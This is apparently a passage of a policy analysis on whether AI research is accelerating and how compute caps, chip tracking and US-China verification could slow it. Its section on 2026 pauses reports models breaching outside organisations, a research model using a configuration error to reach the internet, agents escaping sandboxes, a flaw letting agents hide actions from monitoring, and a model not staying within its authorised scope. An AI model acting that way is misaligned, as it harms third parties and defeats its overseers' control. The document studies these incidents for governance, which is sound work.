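Even then, the acceleration might be short, because AI may speed up some parts of training much more than others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by about half. Further gains are then small until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

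### Whether progress has already accelerated

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress is about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, then without AI assistance Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

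If compute supplied half of Anthropic's progress before the acceleration and has kept growing at the same rate, freezing training compute would now remove only about a quarter of the company's progress. A freeze that also covered experiments would remove considerably more. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about this several times and lacks confidence in its conclusion.

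Other ways of analysing the test scores gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its competitors do. METR also says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

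Anthropic was more cautious. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the company plans stronger security and monitoring for when AI compresses two years of progress into one, and said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. But estimates of the speedup rose quickly that autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes unreleased models.

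Anthropic's finding in August is therefore weak evidence about its pace in October. METR's estimate is just below a doubling, with a margin of error that extends well above and below it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Judging only from the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

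The companies' automation figures measure how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to how much faster the models improve. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. METR's estimate of the speedup in model progress is much smaller, which would make sense if writing code were no longer the slowest part of the work.

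Most of the measured acceleration is in tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, another test, had not accelerated in the same way, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be sure.

For its November update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Choosing what to measure is part of AI research, so this weakness could hold back its automation even while coding ability improves rapidly.

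In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real OpenAI research tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict. Naam thinks that tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier, and that the gap between the two is widening.

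This is strong evidence against assuming that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Naam used little or no Anthropic data and measured how long AI can work successfully on its own. If AI saves researchers time on many short tasks, a company can develop models faster while people still direct the research. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend.

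So Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast even though AI is still far from replacing the company's researchers. Burtsev points out that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop. Telling whether such a loop has begun would require measuring how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and how much harder the next improvement has become. Only the companies have the data to do this.

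## How long a compute limit would keep working

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on training compute, and would weaken it faster if AI systems sped up the research. MIRI concludes that governments may soon lose the chance to use compute policy at all. That claim combines several processes that run at different speeds, and governments could later reverse some of them.

### How fast a threshold loses its force

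Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach today. MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would then leave a 500-fold margin. If methods become g times as efficient each year, that margin would last ln 500 / ln g years.

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g between 3 and 60. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement. The table shows how long the margin would last at three values of g if research keeps its current pace, speeds up or slows down. At half the pace, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long, so a threefold yearly gain becomes 1.7-fold.

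| Yearly gain at today's pace | Twice the pace | Today's pace | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 5.7 years | 11.3 years | 22.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |

The 60-fold figure is uncertain because very high estimates depend heavily on which measure of capability the analyst chooses. The gains may also be smaller for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a yearly gain of about 1.5-fold for these, and at that rate the margin would last 15 years. But a run of 10^24 FLOP is large by the standards of their study, so their finding is only weak evidence that MIRI's cap would last that long. It gives more reason to doubt that a home computer will soon be able to train a dangerous model.

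A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, as the members of Miotti's treaty would. To hold capability constant, it would have to halve the threshold about every eight months if efficiency tripled each year, every three and a half months if efficiency grew tenfold, and every two months if it grew 60-fold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full Parliament's approval. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would then have to monitor more and more compute, or a large amount from the start.

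At some point, no state could enforce the rule. A commenter on MIRI's post about its thresholds thinks 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours, might be enough for a superintelligence. The commenter concludes that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Regulators could limit inference as well, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule that identifies dangerous inference only by its compute would also weaken as better methods reduce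 the compute needed to run a capable model.

### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a strict cap might slow the progress that would make it less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open model families, used in the main stage of training. When the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute used for its experiments.

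About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or on no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no FLOP. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 30% of its peak speed could perform in a day and a half. MIRI's monitoring begins at 250 times that amount, so only its ban on research would stop a comparable discovery. A limit on hardware would restrict some work that a limit on FLOP would miss. For example, ZeRO, a way of splitting a large model across the memory of many chips, needed almost no FLOP, but the researchers tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

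If the surviving half of the innovations accounted for half of the progress, a strict cap would make the threshold last twice as long. It would last more than 11 years instead of under six at a threefold yearly gain, and a little over five years at a tenfold gain.

The true effect could be larger. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often later full-scale tests, so researchers used more compute than Barnett could count. The compute needed for the innovations in his sample also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued, half of the 2028 innovations that needed substantial compute would take more than 10^24 FLOP.

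However, researchers under a cap would probably adapt to smaller experiments. Barnett thinks compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data cover human researchers, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would be better at working with small experiments.

### What governments could and could not undo

*The Closing Window* describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates, in Barnett's judgement, how hard each would be to reverse.

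| What goes wrong | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of chips | Operators defeat the monitoring | Existing chips or new production become untraceable | |
| Thresholds lose force | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Methods keep improving; a new kind of AI, or longer inference, makes thresholds irrelevant |
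| Dangerous models exist | | | A developer trains one; someone releases one; one spreads without human help |
| Politics turns against restraint | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; war or new rivalries divide the major powers | |

AI chips are still fairly concentrated, which would make a compute limit easier to enforce. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered just 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Production is even more concentrated, and Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold.

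But inspectors care about the absolute number of missing chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the capacity of two million H100s. If 1% of those chips disappeared, whoever had them could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. States might also hide chips in military facilities or stockpile them in anticipation of a ban. A government that changed its mind could open a hidden facility to inspectors, but recovering chips from thousands of small owners would be far harder.

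The damage to thresholds is harder to undo, because nobody can withdraw a published training method. Developers are also getting better at training one model across distant sites, which would make a rule based on site size less useful. Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. If those restrictions failed, all the other threats to the threshold would grow.

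The political obstacles look easier to reverse, but some of them have causes that can't be reversed. Eight of the other fourteen developments on Barnett's list would make states more likely to refuse inspections. For example, if chips had spread too widely to find, inspections would have to be more intrusive and would offer less assurance. A new government could accept inspections that the last one refused, as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But it would still have to accept whatever kind of inspection the technology had made necessary.

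### After a model can do the research

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build a model that could. Once either kind of model exists, governments have to restrict inference as well as training, including on small groups of chips.

Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also makes many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. The developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett therefore calls for monitoring the developer's inference, and watching for theft, as soon as such a model exists. Even then, someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

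The model might also not stay unique for long. By October 2026, models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the same gap applied to research ability, a government would have about half a year between the first automated researcher and one that anyone could download. The gap could be longer if developers stopped publishing their best models.

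Even with these problems, some copies are less threatening than others, because a software intelligence explosion would still need large data centres. A government that controlled those data centres could prevent the fastest version, but it could no longer be confident that slower work was not going on elsewhere. That uncertainty matters most if a halt has to last for decades.

Under Barnett's definition, the change may already have happened. *The Closing Window* treats existing models as safe to keep running. But METR's later assessment attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, which could count as substantial help towards building more dangerous models. If so, governments have already passed one of the points that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse. They would still have useful options, because those models need people to direct them and most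 of the compute is in known places. The loss of control seems to happen gradually, as each more capable model makes a limit more expensive and less certain.

### What accumulates behind a limit

A limit can also build up an overhang. Suppose governments capped the size of training runs for two years but left chip production alone. *AI chip production*, from Epoch AI, reports that the world's chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would be about 11 times as large when the cap ended as when it began. Epoch AI's newest estimate is lower, at 2.6-fold for the year to November 2026, which would make the factor about 7.

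If methods also became three times as efficient each year, they would be nine times as efficient after two years, so the first large run after the cap could have 60 to 100 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Without the cap, companies would have made that increase in several steps, with time to study the models in between. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts such a jump among the ways restraint could backfire, because society would not have adapted to the accumulated progress.

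The jump would probably be somewhat smaller in practice. Customers would be using many of the extra chips, and a company that moved them to training would lose revenue. The company would also have no experience training at the intermediate sizes.

An overhang also creates problems before the limit ends. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero explains that exceeding the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it. They also have more to gain, since they could make a larger jump. Raising the limit slowly relieves some of this pressure. If the limit doubled each year while the chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the gap after two years would be 1.7-fold, compared with 7-fold under a fixed limit.

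A longer-lasting limit might create less overhang per year. If AI improved more slowly for five years, companies would probably order fewer chips, and manufacturers would learn less about making better ones. Calero is unsure how strong this effect would be. He also suggests keeping a slowly rising cap until training runs approach their physical limits, when little overhang would be left to release.

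A limit on chip production would leave no stockpile for companies to use when the limit ended. If production stopped for two years and then resumed, the chip stock would start growing again from its old level, so the delay in hardware would be permanent. Companies could not easily catch up by producing faster. Chip production was already limiting the growth of AI compute in 2026, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. But researchers could still apply two years of better methods, unless the government also restricted research.

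### Four kinds of limit compared

The limits that leave the least behind tend to take the longest to work.

| What the government limits | How soon it slows AI | What remains when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Within months, when it blocks the next large model | Many more chips and better methods |
| Compute for experiments | Gradually, because companies can still apply methods they have already found | Many more chips, but fewer new methods |
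| Chip production | Over a year or more | No extra chips, but better methods and perhaps better chip designs |
| Power for data centres | At once if operators must switch off machines, but over years if the rule covers only new sites | Better methods, more efficient chips, and possibly chips waiting for power |

How quickly a production limit takes effect depends on how fast the stock of chips would otherwise grow. At 2.6-fold growth a year, stopping production would leave the stock about a fifth smaller than expected after three months, 62% smaller after one year and 85% smaller after two. These figures ignore chips already on their way to data centres, which would make the early effect even weaker. A production limit would therefore be valuable in a halt lasting several years, but it would do little against a software intelligence explosion that was over in a few months.

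A limit on experiments would act sooner on such an explosion, especially if it also covered the AI workers. But it has a gap that the other limits lack, because a company under a cap could still use methods published by other companies and universities. Calero notes this problem and says the cap might therefore have to cover the whole field. He would add a limit on training runs because restrictions on research compute take longer to affect what models can do. Limits on training may also slow the search for methods that work only in large models, such as reasoning, which would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2.

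Power is the least precise target for a limit. A ban on new data centres would affect every other use of AI and still let compute grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, so each unit of power supplied about a third more compute every year. A company with a fixed power supply could probably increase its compute at a similar rate by replacing old chips.

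Limits measured in FLOP or H100-equivalents also weaken as chips gain better memory and faster connections, which let the same nominal compute run more AI agents. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same nominal compute could therefore run almost 80% more agents than a year earlier. A government that wanted to limit the number of automated researchers would have to account for this.

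### Acting without a visible point of no return

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to test whether a model could build a dangerous successor by itself. Barnett expects that governments may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it, and he advises them to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

This reasoning could justify acting at any time, so a government cannot use it to decide when to act or how much to give up. Nobody could see a point of no return in 2019 either, when GPT-2 was the frontier, and a cap at that level would have prevented nearly everything useful that language models have done since.

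The objection is stronger against a halt than against what Barnett recommends in *The Closing Window*. He asks governments to find existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would cost little compared with a halt, and most would be useful even if governments never restricted AI. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly favours "building the brakes" so that governments can use them if the evidence of danger strengthens. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so they may have to start before the uncertainty is resolved.

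Delaying some of these steps does measurable harm that does not depend on an invisible threshold. Barnett suggests that governments require new AI chips to report their location. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and few chips are retired, such a requirement would cover about 62% of the world's AI compute after one year and 85% after two. Starting a year later would delay those percentages by a year and leave 2.6 times as much untracked compute to find. This argument for acting early would weaken if the growth in chips slowed.

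Erosion gives a similar reason to decide early on a training limit, because with each year of delay the limit must be set 3 to 60 times lower to have the same effect. But a training limit costs much more than a register of chips, and waiting a year also produces better evidence about the danger. Early action can also be hard to undo, and *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act on too little information.

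So the case for acting early is strong for registering chips and requiring reports, but weaker for stopping research. The hardest decision is whether to stop a training run that might produce an automated researcher. If a government waits for proof, the model will already exist, and nobody will be able to verify its deletion. To prevent that, the government would have to stop runs based on forecasts, and some of those runs would have been harmless.

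## Whether governments and companies can impose a slowdown in time

The closest thing to a slowdown of AI research in 2026 was voluntary. After their models attacked outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. This showed that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. A slowdown that continued after the companies wanted to resume would need laws and inspectors, and probably an agreement with China.

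### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the latest models it intended to release.

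Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped the training and internal use of its frontier models. They resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

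The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

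OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as a model the company had held back. A shelved model can still do research inside the company. OpenAI now requires a safety review before its employees use a model for practical work, but OpenAI sets the review's requirements.

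Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In February, Anthropic had already dropped a broader promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise with this exception offers the least protection in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to take risks.

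OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop even while its rivals keep working. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but the delays were short. METR's time horizon for AI tasks has recently been doubling every 3.6 months, so even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for 11 days, it would have lost only about a tenth of a doubling.

The new safeguards have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. A fixed number of chips could then run about 17% fewer AI workers. But OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate, growth would make up the loss in less than two months.

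The companies also had strong self-interested reasons to stop, because a model that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. They would have less reason to stop a model that speeds up research, since it gives them an advantage. OpenAI resumed training once it was satisfied with its repairs, whereas a binding slowdown would have to continue even when a company believed its systems were secure. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies would voluntarily accept a binding slowdown.

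### What existing laws can reach

None of the main laws on frontier AI limits how much compute a company may use. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law only trigger extra duties.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The company could then lose a large market, which would slow the revenue loop. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing done before a model's release there. An American company could use a model for its own research for months before the Commission had clear authority over it.

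California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a company could stop training, fix the fault and resume before its report was due.

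New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also relies on safety plans and incident reports rather than limits on research. Chan and colleagues consider the reporting rules in both state laws and the EU's code of practice inadequate for tracking automated research.

The voluntary White House accord adds external auditors and internal controls, but no limit on compute. Auditors could in principle examine models that a company uses only internally, if the company gave them access. Chan and colleagues suggest making such access compulsory for some companies and placing independent supervisors inside them. They compare this with the way American agencies permanently inspect nuclear plants and national banks.

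A law could also slow the automation of research without limiting chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do research as well as people at the same cost and companies replacing their researchers with it. Regulation could keep people involved after AI could do the research without them, for instance by requiring Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits.

### Policies that already restrict compute

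American export controls show that a government can restrict access to chips quickly. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect three days later. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule does little to slow the American laboratories where an intelligence explosion is most likely to begin.

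The rule came quickly partly because a system of export licences, and officials to administer it, already existed. No comparable system exists for training runs inside the United States. Political will also varies. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before his trip to China, and he told reporters that he did not want to insult the Chinese just before arriving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department in restricting certain Nvidia chips. Trump has also suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

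It is hard to measure how much the controls have slowed China because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The controls may have kept China from closing its gap of six to seven months, while access to American models and methods has kept the gap from widening.

Local opposition to data centres has slowed AI companies, although the residents and officials who block projects are usually not trying to delay automated research. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in early 2026. There is no good estimate of how much compute these cancellations removed, but the world's AI computing capacity still grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, and it might have grown faster without them.

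### How states could check an international limit

A state is unlikely to limit its AI research for long if it suspects a rival is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, examines how states could check one another's compliance without exposing their models to theft.

Inspectors would have to establish that a data centre's operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the operator did not use the same chips for anything else on a large scale, and that the state had no large hidden clusters. A cheating state would choose whichever of these checks was easiest to evade, so excellent monitoring of known data centres would be of little use if inspectors could not find secret ones.

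Baker and colleagues identify six ways, or layers, of gathering the evidence:

| Layer | What inspectors would observe | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The software a chip runs and a record of its activity | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them | States might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers still need to develop the taps and the analysis | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
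| Physical sensors | Power use and other signs of how hard chips are working | The sensors and analysis need development | Small violations could fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | States could start with little preparation | A small, loyal team might keep a secret |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in employees' accounts | States could start with little preparation | Employees might lie successfully |
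| National intelligence | Intercepted communications, human sources and hacked systems | Agencies already do this work | Other states may not trust the evidence |

The features in chips include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which can let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic. Together, these features could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip was doing. But a state would have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a flaw in the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the features to be vulnerable.

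Sensors would work more like an audit. The operator would declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on a computer both sides trusted. If the results matched, the declared work was probably genuine. Inspectors would then use power readings to estimate how much computing the data centre had done in total. If the declared work accounted for only part of that total, the operator might have run something in secret.

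The margin of error in inspections matters a great deal. Suppose inspectors could measure the computing in a data centre with 100,000 H100s to within 5%. The operator might then hide the work of 5,000 chips. Running at 30% of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's agreement would ban training, in about eight days.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for the less demanding task of checking activities that use thousands of chips for several months. This would cover a frontier training run and the tens of thousands of automated researchers and experiments in a large software intelligence explosion, but not reliably the small clusters in MIRI's proposal. The methods therefore suit an agreement to slow the leading companies better than one meant to prevent dangerous research everywhere for decades. Baker and colleagues also doubt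 that verification could keep AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

Finding the computation would also be easier than deciding whether it broke the rules. Inspectors can compare training FLOP with a numerical limit, but to enforce a limit on automated research they need a definition they can apply to code and data. Baker and colleagues leave writing such rules to others.

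Automation would weaken whistleblowing and interviews, since fewer people would know about a secret project. The technical methods depend less on how many people work on a project but need the most development. If companies automate research before engineers have built and tested the sensors and taps, inspectors could lose their best current sources of evidence with nothing ready to replace them.

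If inspectors did not trust the technical checks, operators could switch off their chips, as MIRI's agreement would require, but this would also shut down useful services. States might accept a slowdown more readily than a halt, but Barnett points out that it would need much the same monitoring, at least if they wanted to be confident that everyone was complying.

### What nuclear inspections can teach

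The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Its successor, New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors checked the numbers of missiles, bombers and warheads at a base against the numbers the other side had declared.

This worked partly because the weapons were few and had an obvious purpose. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a missile counted at one inspection was still a missile at the next. AI companies have millions of chips, and the same chip can serve customers one day and train a prohibited model the next. Inspectors could confirm where the chips were with occasional visits, but they would need continuous monitoring to know how the chips were used between visits.

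Nuclear treaties could also tolerate a little undetected cheating. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries that each had more than a thousand warheads. MIRI's proposed halt could not tolerate any undetected cheating, but an agreement to slow frontier research by a year or two could tolerate some, as long as secret projects stayed well behind the leading companies.

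The precedent is more encouraging on secrecy. Baker and colleagues point out that the two nuclear powers told each other where their weapons bases were, even though this risked making the bases easier to attack. Inspectors could also count warheads under covers that hid their design. States might similarly reveal where their data centres are while keeping model weights and algorithms secret, if Confidential Computing or trusted inspection computers worked well enough.

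American export controls now block chips for harmless uses as well as military ones. The government might allow more sales if better verification technology let it check how buyers used their chips. That would give Nvidia and its customers a reason to support the technology.

### How far the American and Chinese governments have got

By December 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments had begun to discuss the risks of advanced AI but had announced no limit on its development. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

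*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical except for their names for the technology. The White House calls the meetings a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

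Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning to have "no illusions" about the countries' differences. Shared testing methods could help inspectors later, but they would not require either country to delay a model.

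Reports differ on what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's narrower account from the next day, that the leaders agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would restrict how armies use AI but would not affect research inside companies. The report of wider guardrails does not explain what they would require, so it is weak evidence of progress towards a slowdown.

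The two governments also want different things from cooperation. Xi has urged countries to share open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Wider access to models and computing would make a later limit harder to enforce. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed controls but acknowledged that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

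Chips may be the hardest issue. A limit that froze each country's compute at its present level would preserve the American advantage, so China would probably demand more chips or a lower American limit in return. But the United States tightened its export controls three days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures if the United States went further. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Regular meetings and an incident channel could make later negotiations easier, but neither side has yet shown that it wants to negotiate a limit.

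### Laws and treaties against the forecasts

In December 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, was 15 months away. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for its Automated Coder milestone range from 2027 to 2030. These dates refer to different levels of automation, and all could be wrong by years. But the time left before them can be roughly compared with how long earlier laws and treaties took.

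| Precedent | From first proposal or talks to taking effect | Date of effect if similar work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | One year, 2025 to 2026 | January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months, 2025 to 2027 | Late 2028 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | More than five years, 2021 to 2026 | 2032 |
| START | More than 12 years, 1982 to 1994 | 2039 |
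| New START | Less than two years, 2009 to 2011 | Late 2028 |

Only a law enacted as quickly as California's would be in place before OpenAI's target date, and California had already debated and vetoed a broader bill in 2024. California's law also requires much less of companies than a limit on research would. If automation took until 2030, several of the other precedents would be fast enough.

A crisis could shorten these times. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that led rival powers to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Governments could also use powers they already have, as the United States did with its November chip rule. But even in a crisis, they could not immediately deploy inspection equipment that nobody has finished developing. Built-in chip features would take especially long to spread, because chips already in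 use would lack them.

A temporary domestic pause could begin much sooner, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would need almost no preparation. But China could catch up within about a year.

The difference between the two nuclear treaties suggests that governments could shorten the wait for an international limit by gaining experience with inspections early. New START took less than two years partly because American and Russian officials already had decades of such experience. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes with companies and trying to defeat the monitoring before states rely on it. Inspectors could start in a single large data centre, with the owner's consent, long before the United States and China agree on what to limit.
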